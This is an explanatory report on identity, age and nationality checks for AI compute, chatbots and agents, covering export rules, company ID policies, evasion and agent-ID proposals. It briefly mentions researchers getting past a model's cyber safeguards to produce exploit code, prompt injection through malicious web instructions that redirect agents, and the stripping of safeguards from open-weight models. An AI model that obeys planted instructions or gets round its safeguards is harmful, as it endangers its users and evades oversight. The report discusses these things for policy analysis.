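The draft seems to have gone no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, though the entry relies on a March 2025 copy of the document.

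The department has since used export controls to require a narrower kind of customer check. Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them from a data centre in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for indirect ownership from those places.

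The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast a group of chips can work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $13 million a year, so the rule doesn't affect hobbyists. It requires checking where a company and its owners are based, rather than identifying every user. Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

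Congress has considered regulating rented computing power more directly. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips, whereas the November rule covers their export and use. The act had evidently not become law by 26 June, when Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to close the same gap. Their bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

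### Who the threshold catches

The cost of reaching a threshold is a good guide to who would have to identify themselves. It equals the number of operations divided by the useful speed of one chip, converted into hours and multiplied by the hourly rent. The table is based on an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

| Threshold in operations | Chip-hours | Cost | Who could afford it |
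| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million | A large AI company |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | $139,000 | A small company or a university laboratory |
| 10²¹ | 690 | $1,400 | A hobbyist |

The start-up with 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in a little less than five months. Someone renting a single server with eight chips would pass 10²¹ in under four days. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²¹ would therefore turn a short list of companies into a long list that includes private individuals. Biden's order used 10²⁶ for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data, so it could have applied to a university biology department.

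These figures are for an H100 running at about 40% of its maximum speed. Nvidia's later B200 is more than twice as fast at the same kind of arithmetic. At 40% of its maximum speed, it would need about 31 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶, so it would make the training run cheaper only if it rented for less than about $4.50 an hour. Experiments and failed attempts can bring a developer's total use to two to four times that of the final training run, according to Egan and Heim, so a threshold applied to everything a customer rents would catch more companies than one applied to single runs.

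A fixed threshold gradually catches smaller customers as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $4.3 million after ten years. The threshold would then cover many more companies, but still no hobbyists. Inflation has had a similar effect on the $10,000 threshold for cash reports at American banks.

Better algorithms could have a much larger effect. Suppose they halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After ten years, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²³. If prices also fell as assumed above, it would cost about $4,200 to train. These rates are illustrations, not forecasts, but regulators may have to choose between keeping the threshold at 10²⁶, which would miss models with the abilities that worried them, and lowering it to follow those abilities,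 which would eventually mean checking individuals. Some of those individuals could avoid cloud providers altogether by buying a few chips.

Egan and Heim accept that the computing threshold may have to fall as algorithms improve, but they think it could also rise if society gets better at handling the risks. They warn against trying to cover every AI model, because the government would get too much information to be useful. They expect few borderline cases at first, since most customers use either very little computing power or far more than the threshold.

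### What industry objects to

Most of the documented opposition to these rules comes from companies and their allies, and is largely about cost, feasibility and trade. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, called the 2024 draft too broad and said there was little evidence that it would work. Its case included an identity objection, since it mentioned internet users who value their privacy, but it was also defending members who would have had to pay for the checks.

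*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that the rule could divert money and attention from real cyber defence. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that used valid accounts to get into computer networks. Identity checks would do little to stop someone who logs in as a customer the provider has already identified. This is a serious problem for a rule against hacking but a smaller one for a rule about training runs, because the real customer would probably notice somebody else using thousands of its chips.

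The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 because its tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could implement the tracking. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. If Foster is right, the association may have objected partly because its members do not want to bear the cost. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, makes the commercial argument openly, urging Congress to keep measures that could hurt the AI chip industry out of the defence bill.

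Foreign governments complain instead that Washington should not decide who may use computers in their countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, amid protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and introduced new licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security may consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

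The Diffusion Rule is the clearest case of opponents blocking a rule on AI computing power. Their arguments were about trade and sovereignty, so the case provides very little evidence of how much people who dislike identity checks would resist such a rule.

### Which of the older objections apply

A registry of data centres would require nothing from people who fear the mark of the beast, but customer checks would require directors and owners to give their government ID numbers. A founder who had refused a Social Security number on religious grounds could be unable to comply, though that founder would probably already have had trouble opening the company's bank account.

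The privacy objection is also weak for large companies, since a record of how many chips a firm rents does not reveal where anyone lives or worships. It is much stronger against the 2024 draft, which covered individuals. Some people use proxy services to hide who or where they are, and an identity check would take away part of what they are paying for. Even a registry limited to companies could do damage if it leaked, because it might contain the home addresses of people who run AI companies, and foreign spies could use it to identify firms worth attacking.

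Function creep is a more realistic worry. Officials could extend a scheme for companies to individuals just by lowering the threshold, and few people would notice. Egan and Heim suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that all the customers the order covered would get light checks and only the largest would get thorough ones. A critic could reasonably see this as a path to checking everyone. Supporters could answer much of the objection by writing the threshold into law and requiring a vote to lower it.

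A government that can order a cloud provider to stop serving a start-up could destroy the business within weeks, before any court had looked at the evidence. The start-up would need a quick way to appeal, as did the Canadian protesters who lost access to their bank accounts.

A libertarian who thinks a company should not need permission to train a model might accept a duty to report the training run afterwards, but a late report would do little to help a government stop a dangerous run before it finished.

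Egan and Heim also want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail them. They expect this body to share information and align standards rather than govern. But someone who shares Thiel's fear of a world state could object that it would closely resemble the network of financial agreements he already complains about. The November rule gives a great deal of power to one government, but that is a different problem from a world state, since China and others are free to make their own chips and set their own rules.

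These religious and libertarian objections to cloud checks are mostly inferred from what people have said about ID cards, banks and world government. The argument about permission is an exception, because its supporters have already written it into law.

### The right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limits state regulation of the private ownership and use of computers. Any restriction on the lawful use of "computational resources" that infringes on citizens' rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines these resources to include hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and analogue tools.

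The test resembles the one that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) sets for burdens on religion. The government must have an interest "of the highest order" that it cannot achieve by less restrictive means. But the objector does not need a religious belief, so a Montanan who thinks the state should not license computers gets a kind of protection that RFRA reserves for religious objectors.

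Montana could still regulate AI under the law. Its non-exhaustive list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Preventing a biological attack would surely qualify too. Operators of critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system must have a risk management policy. An earlier version of the bill would have required them to be able to shut the system down.

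A state compute registry might survive the Montana test, depending on what it required and which training runs it covered. The law expressly covers permits and conditions, so the state would have to justify making a company register before it trained a model. A duty to report a training run afterwards might not count as a restriction. A state could plausibly argue that a rule for runs above 10²⁶ operations was narrowly tailored to catastrophic risks, but a threshold of 10²¹, which would also cover hobbyists, would be much harder to defend.

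ALEC, the group behind the model law against central bank digital currencies, made its model Right to Compute Act one of its "Essential Policy Solutions" for 2026. Its policy director, Jake Morabito, supported a similar New Hampshire bill, HB 1124, in written testimony to a House committee (*Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*). He argues that the bill "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government". He counts more than 2,000 state bills on AI and automation since 2022 and worries about what complying with such laws would cost small businesses. He also says the right to compute is no "blank check" for harmful conduct. His argument combines the libertarian principle with the ordinary business complaint about regulation.

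These laws leave large gaps in protection against identity checks. Montana's law restricts only state and local government, so a cloud company may still demand a passport from every customer. A later Montana legislature could repeal the law or add an exception, although courts might still consider its claim that the right follows from the state constitution. The law also doesn't affect what California requires of AI developers in California.

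A state law cannot block a federal one, and Montana's act expressly leaves federal law in place. Montana could hold out against REAL ID for about ten years because the federal government needed the state to issue the licences. But the Commerce Department can enforce its chip export rules by dealing directly with the companies.

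## Checking who uses an AI model

OpenAI and Anthropic have already chosen to ask some users for a selfie and a passport or driving licence. Lawmakers also want chatbots to check users' ages. In June 2026, the US government issued an order that Anthropic could have applied only if it knew its users' nationalities.

An identity check establishes which person is using an account. An age check only has to show that the person is old enough, and a nationality check only which country they are a citizen of. But a passport shows a person's identity, age and nationality, so a company that collects passports for one purpose can easily use them for another.

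### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI started checking organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), passing the check gave developers access to advanced models, and each ID could verify only one organisation. A person therefore had to show a government ID even when the customer was a company.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now distinguishes between verifying a business, by its registration or tax number, and verifying a person, by a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Some products require one or both checks. Customers who fail keep whatever access they already had. The page does not state who keeps the documents or for how long.

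Staff cannot override the result of an identity check. A developer in Taiwan wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, that the check locked after finding a mismatch between a Chinese-language ID and an account in English, and that the developer could not try again with a passport. This is one person's report, but it describes the kind of accidental exclusion that critics of digital ID warn about.

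OpenAI may also ask ordinary users for ID, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company cannot make exceptions. American law rarely gives customers a right to a religious exemption from a private company's rules, so a believer who refuses to show ID will usually have to accept the company's decision.

The checks are stricter for people who want help with computer security. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so OpenAI's models normally refuse some security requests. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, reduces those refusals for approved users. Individuals must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and, since 1 October 2026, at least one physical security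 key registered to their account. OpenAI rejects anyone whose ID shows they are under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region.

Someone who refuses these checks can still use ChatGPT with its normal safeguards. That is a fairly mild penalty for most people, but a serious one for a security researcher whose competitors have been approved. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the checks as one protection that works together with others, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they will stop all misuse.

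### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for ID in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons. The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. By the end of August the company was also verifying businesses, which must give their registration details and the ID of the person acting for them.

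Persona, an outside verification company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not copy the images or train its models on them. Like any company, it may have to hand them over in response to a valid legal demand.

Anthropic's new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July, covers only consumer accounts. It lists the information the company may collect, including ID numbers, dates of birth and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of a face that software can compare with another image. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* points out that the policy does not explain what would lead to a check.

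According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the checks were for a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts. If so, a flagged user who refuses the check will probably lose access. But the help page describes more occasions for checks than Aciman did, and a critic worried about function creep would trust the help page.

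Anthropic checks age separately. Claude's consumer version is for adults only, and people confirm they are at least 18 when they open an account. If Anthropic later sees signs that a user is younger, it disables the account until the user passes a check by a different company, Yoti. The user can let software estimate their age from a selfie, upload an ID, or share proof from Yoti's app that they are over 18. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti deletes the images and personal data right after the check, and that Anthropic learns only whether the user passed.

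| Check | Who faces it | Who holds the documents | Cost of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI organisation verification | Developers who want certain models or features | OpenAI's help page does not state this | No new access, but existing access continues |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Individuals who want fewer refusals on security work | OpenAI's help page does not state this | Normal ChatGPT safeguards |
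| Anthropic identity check | Some flagged accounts and users of certain capabilities | Persona | Probably the account, if it was flagged |
| Anthropic age check | Accounts that seem to belong to a minor | Yoti, until it has checked the age | The account |

Both companies reject digital driving licences for their identity checks. A Claude user who has to prove their identity must photograph their whole identity document, whereas a customer in a British pub can prove their age without showing their address. The companies may have good reasons, since software can easily fake a picture of a phone screen. But the identity checks now in use give people little of the privacy that digital credentials could offer.

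### The backlash

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification* reported that some users were worried as soon as Anthropic announced the checks in April. The new policy made people angrier in June. Biometric Update quotes an AI-generated summary of a Reddit thread. The summary described users as "overwhelmingly against" the policy and called it a betrayal of trust.

Many of them objected to Persona in particular. Founders Fund, an investment firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, had already responded to similar complaints from users of the chat service Discord, saying that Thiel was not on the board and had no role in running the company. Thiel himself warns that a world state would monitor every keystroke, so it is surprising that his firm has invested in both the chatbot's maker and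 the company that checks its users' passports. But his opinions are not evidence that Persona misuses its data.

ID documents collected for these checks can leak. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have seen ID photographs from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. Anthropic's arrangement carries a similar risk because an outside company, Persona, stores ID documents so that users can appeal. Persona was not the contractor in the Discord case.

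The reports of the backlash give no figure for how many people stopped using Claude. The number can't be estimated reliably from complaints, because people who are content with a policy seldom post about it, and some who threaten to leave will stay. A fall in Claude's use that summer would also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic's best models were unavailable to everyone for nearly three weeks in June.

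### The order to bar foreigners

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to defend their systems.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its AI models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

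The order took effect immediately. Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic had been checking passports since April, but only for a small share of its customers. A nationality rule would also apply to the many people who use Claude through software that other companies have built on it, and Anthropic may know only those companies. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that they might have to control foreign employees' access even when a program sends the requests automatically. The firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

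Checking passports might not have been enough to establish who counted as foreign. American export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a French engineer with a green card would be allowed to use a controlled technology. But Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) included green-card holders among those the order barred. To apply the order person by person, Anthropic would have needed to know which definition the government meant, and then to check immigration status as well as nationality.

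Some websites falsely reported that Fable 5 had returned around 18 June with compulsory identity checks and blocks based on nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions, which had published the claim, withdrew it on 22 June, when both models were still suspended.

The government relaxed the order for organisations first. On 26 June, it approved access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

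In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) takes these conditions from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who kept the power to reimpose the controls. The conditions did not include checking users' nationality. Anthropic had published its new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order (PPC Land, *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*), so the policy was not a response to it.

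Anthropic did not know every user's nationality, which most consumer services have no reason to ask about. Religious or libertarian resistance did not create this gap, and there is no sign that the company had planned to record the information and gave up because people objected. The episode shows that when a rule depends on who someone is and nobody has checked, a company may have to apply it to everyone.

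Most criticism of the order was about other things too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "cartoonish". Ball was also baffled that an administration in favour of selling advanced chips to China wanted to keep American models from the British. Others thought the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch". Their concern resembles the civil libertarian worry about a government that can cut people off, except that here the government cut off whole countries at once.

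The order gives AI companies a reason to check nationality in advance, so that they could keep serving Americans if a similar order were issued. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed such controls. If companies build them, identity checks will have spread because another rule created the need, which is one way critics expect a voluntary ID to become compulsory.

Some users suspect that nationality already matters. In October, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality was the cause. An older version of Anthropic's help page listed opening an account in an unsupported location as one reason for a ban after verification, but people can open an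 account outside the country that issued their passport.

### Age checks for chatbots

The pressure for age checks comes largely from parents. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company and testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The following month, Character.AI announced it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

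In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate friendship or romance, for anyone under 18. It would also require every user of an AI chatbot to have an account and prove their age with a government ID or another commercially reasonable method. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age.

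The bill's age checks would therefore affect many more people than its ban. An adult who wanted a chatbot to help with a spreadsheet would have to prove their age, even if they never used AI companions.

State laws have mostly required less. Under California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, a company must provide special protections for users it knows are minors, but it does not have to check everyone's age. New York requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. Under another California law, due to take effect in January 2027, the person setting up a phone or computer enters the user's age. The device then passes an age range to apps, and nobody has to show an ID. Children can still lie about their age, though a parent who sets up the device can make this harder.

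The leading court case is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the US Supreme Court decided in June 2025. Texas had required age checks on websites where more than a third of the content was sexual material harmful to minors. The justices upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep such material from children, and that adults have no constitutional right to avoid proving their age to see it. He considered any burden on adults incidental, so the law did not have to pass the strictest constitutional test. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that it did, because the law burdened speech that adults have a right to see.

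*Paxton* remains good support for age checks on a chatbot that produces pornography. It is much weaker support for checks on a general-purpose model, because most of what people ask about is lawful for children to read. The government might defend the GUARD Act by arguing that an AI companion is a dangerous product rather than a speaker. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to decide, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If other courts agreed, an age rule would be much easier to defend.

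### Why religious conservatives disagree about age checks

Many religious conservatives want age checks. The Southern Baptist Convention's policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, supported Texas in *Paxton*. Louisiana was the first state to require age checks for pornography, under a law sponsored by Laurie Schlegel, a Republican legislator and sex addiction therapist.

Religious supporters of age checks argue that children need protection from things they cannot yet judge, and that parents cannot supervise every screen. Shops already have to check young customers' ages before selling alcohol, and few people think this oppresses adults. A chatbot that tells a lonely 13-year-old it loves them may do more harm than a bottle of beer. Many believers see a company that comes between parents and their child as a greater threat to the family than an age check is to privacy.

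Civil libertarians reply that a company can't identify children without also checking adults. The ACLU helped represent the websites in *Paxton*, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes the GUARD Act. People ask chatbots about things they might not tell a doctor, such as an abusive husband or a drinking problem. Some of them will not ask if they have just shown an ID, even if the company never looks at the conversation. A ban can also cut teenagers off from useful help, and those with violent parents may have few other places to get it.

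The comparison with alcohol helps the supporters more if the company learns only that a user is an adult, as Anthropic does from Yoti, than if it keeps a passport scan alongside the user's conversations, because a barman does not record what his customers talk about. A law could answer much of the privacy objection by forbidding companies to keep the documents, as the Texas law does, but it would not satisfy adults who think they should not need permission to ask a question.

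Prophecy writers worry for a different reason. The ministry Amazing Facts expects governments to use digital ID against people who keep the Sabbath. Its warning is about digital ID in general, so applying it to chatbots is an inference, but an age check for every chatbot would give many more people a reason to get a digital ID. In Louisiana, for example, residents can prove their age to pornography sites with LA Wallet, the state's digital driving licence, so an age-check law that conservative Christians welcomed made a digital ID more useful.

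Religious support for age checks is compatible, up to a point, with religious resistance to digital identity. A Baptist could support an age check for pornography, which nobody needs, and still refuse one for an AI tool that people need at work. As more jobs depend on AI, some people who now support age checks might reconsider.

### Getting around the checks

The best evidence on avoidance comes from Britain, where pornography sites have had to check visitors' ages properly since 25 July 2025. Many people responded by using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their internet traffic through another country so that they appear to be there. Proton, a VPN company, reported that hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400%.

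That figure sounds enormous partly because few people sign up for a VPN in a normal hour. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that the number of people using VPN apps each day rose from about 650,000 before the rules to a peak of more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Ofcom estimates that around 14 million British adults watch pornography online, so the extra VPN users equalled about 5% of that number at the peak and 2% by November. The comparison is rough because it sets daily VPN users against everyone who watches and leaves out VPNs that are not apps, but it suggests that most viewers did not respond by using a VPN every day.

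People who left pornography sites with age checks may have gone to sites without them. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), David Lang and colleagues studied Google searches in American states that had introduced these checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs rose by 24%. Moving to a site that ignores the law is easier than installing a VPN, and that site may be worse for a teenager.

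A VPN can help users avoid a rule that applies only in one country, as the GUARD Act would. It would be less useful against the checks that AI companies now run. Anthropic can ask a flagged user for ID wherever they seem to be, and a passport shows the user's nationality even if a VPN hides their location.

Borrowing an account is often simpler. A teenager can use a parent's, and a person who has passed an identity check can sell theirs. OpenAI makes this harder by letting each person verify only one account or organisation. A dishonest user could still lend out that account or type in someone else's questions.

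Open-weight models are the largest gap in identity checks. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer without an account. The developer can't check the user's passport, see the conversation or take the model back, and a skilled user can remove most of its safeguards.

The order against Fable 5 illustrates the problem. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government and found that several weaker models could also identify them. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests covered only a few fairly simple flaws. Still, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could have used other models to find those flaws.

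How much evasion matters depends on the purpose of the check. An age rule that keeps most 13-year-olds away from AI companions achieves much of its purpose, even though a few will install a small open-weight model on a gaming computer. A check meant to prevent a biological attack has to stop the few people most determined to get around it. It can still work while the dangerous ability exists only in models that companies run on their own servers. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, the check mostly burdens honest users.

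The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer, so many people who want to run one privately have to rent a server. A government that wanted to know who these people are could make cloud providers identify even their small customers, but that would revive the privacy objections to the American draft rule of 2024.

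## Identifying AI agents

A train company cannot easily tell whether a visitor to its website is a person or an AI agent. An agent ID would identify the visitor as an agent, but it would not have to name the person who sent it. The older objections to digital identity apply more strongly the easier it is to trace the ID to that person.

### What an agent ID contains

Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier in two parts, one for the AI system and one for the particular running copy. The ID would also link to a description of the system, a database of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. Linking agents' IDs matters because agents can divide up their work. In one scenario, a scammer's agent starts several other agents, perhaps at different AI companies, and has each one phone victims. An investigator could trace a single call back to the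 original agent by following the IDs.

The website also has to know that the ID is genuine. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the website, forge one in the name of a reputable AI company, or attach a real one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing technology could deal with all three attacks. Ordinary web encryption protects the ID in transit, and a cryptographic signature shows who issued it. The issuer could stop another agent from using a copied ID by binding the ID to the original agent's messages, much as some image generators attach a signed record to each picture.

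A genuine ID can still contain wrong information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had not updated its published description of GPT-4 since the first release, despite releasing newer versions. Certificates can mislead too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found websites with a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

Even an accurate ID is little help in predicting what an agent will do next. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that malicious text on a web page can change an agent's goals just after the agent has passed every check.

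### Buying a train ticket

Suppose Priya asks an AI agent to buy her a train ticket, and the agent chooses a seat and pays on the train company's website. The agent could have one of three kinds of ID, which differ in how closely they link it to Priya. An agent-only ID names just the agent, an operator ID also names the company that runs it, and a principal-linked ID can be traced to Priya.

With an agent-only ID, the train company would see a string of characters and the agent's record. If the agent started reserving hundreds of seats without paying, the company could block it and warn other websites. Because the ID would reveal nothing about Priya to the state, an investigator would have to find the person responsible in some other way, such as through the payment.

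She would not be anonymous if she paid by card, though, because her bank has identified her under know-your-customer rules and can see that she paid a train company.

Businesses can also build a profile from an ID without a name. If Priya used the same agent for months, they could follow it from shop to shop, which Chan and colleagues compare to the way cookies track people across websites. One purchase in Priya's own name could then link her to everything else the agent had done. A new ID for every task would prevent much of this, but would also erase the history that helps businesses decide whether to trust the agent.

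An operator ID would give the train company somebody to complain to, and it can do this without revealing who Priya is. The state might still trace her through the operator, because an investigator could ask for her account details and a court could order the operator to hand them over. But if she had opened the account with just an email address, the operator might not know her name.

Operator IDs work badly for people who run an open-weight model on their own computer. If Priya did this, she would be the operator, so the train company would have to accept an ID that named her, accept one that named nobody, or turn her agent away. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ID requirements could lock such people out or force them to use a company's agent. They suggest issuing IDs to these people through an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

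For a principal-linked ID, someone has to check who Priya is and link her identity to her agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this identity binding and compares it to a car's number plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. The train company doesn't need to see her name. A trusted intermediary could keep it and release it only if something went wrong, or the ID could show only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

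How the check works determines what the state would learn. If the train company had to confirm the ID with a government register at every purchase, the government could build a record of what Priya buys. The ACLU has the same worry about digital driving licences that report each use. If a private intermediary held her name and took no part in individual purchases, the government would have to ask the intermediary for it.

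| Type of ID | What the train company learns | What an investigator learns | What the state learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-only | Which agent it is, and its record | What else the same agent has done | Nothing about Priya from the ID itself |
| Operator | Also which company runs the agent | Whom to ask for Priya's account details | Her name, if the operator knows it and has to disclose it |
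| Principal-linked | Her name, or only that a real person is responsible | Her name, from the ID or the intermediary | Her purchases, if a government register confirms each one; otherwise what it asks for |

If a law firm's AI agent had bought the ticket, the principal would be the firm, which is a legal person, so even an ID linked to the principal would not have to identify a human being.

### Stolen and borrowed IDs

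An ID that leads to Priya does not prove that she wanted what the agent did. A thief could steal the ID and use another agent to buy things in her name. Chan and colleagues warn that trusting IDs too much could lead to false accusations against people who lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. They think investigators should probably not rely on an ID alone.

People can also lend their IDs, or use them to buy something for somebody else, as adults do when they buy alcohol for teenagers. The borrower could damage the ID's reputation, which might discourage lending, but a person paid enough by a criminal may not care.

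IDs would also help attackers choose their targets. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that leaked records could show which agents are worth attacking and which websites they use. An attacker could plant malicious instructions on one of those websites and get the agent to transfer money. If the ID were linked to the agent's principal, the leak might also reveal who owned the money.

Delegation can break the link between an agent and its principal. Priya's agent might ask a second agent to compare prices, and the second might ask a third to make the payment. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard ready for general use that would let the train company verify this chain back to Priya. Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, but websites have no common way to describe that authority, so their software cannot reliably check this.

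In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a system that combines a cryptographic key with a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of its usual behaviour and a signed link to a human owner. In their example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 for 30 days. The agent normally responds in about 200 milliseconds, and the system raises an alarm if that time changes by more than 45 milliseconds (three standard deviations). When the response time rises to 280 milliseconds, the system warns Alice that someone may have swapped the model, and she withdraws the agent's permission. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait about 13 minutes, which gives the withdrawal time to take effect.

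A swapped model that took 230 milliseconds would not set off this alarm, and a slow network might cause a false one. Ramil and colleagues concede that their system can show which owner is liable but cannot make that owner pay, beyond any money locked up in advance. The owner may be known only by a pseudonym, so a victim could have proof that somebody owes them money without knowing whom to sue.

### Standards and law

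The US standards institute NIST is still working out what to do about agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026). The centre asked what information an agent's identity needs, whether that information should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie the identity to particular hardware, software or organisations. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

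NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still describes only a potential project and invites comments. The centre has released a summary of the responses and plans to draft a project description. Even if the project goes ahead, it may not help with Priya's ticket, because the proposal concerns agents in "enterprise settings", as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes.

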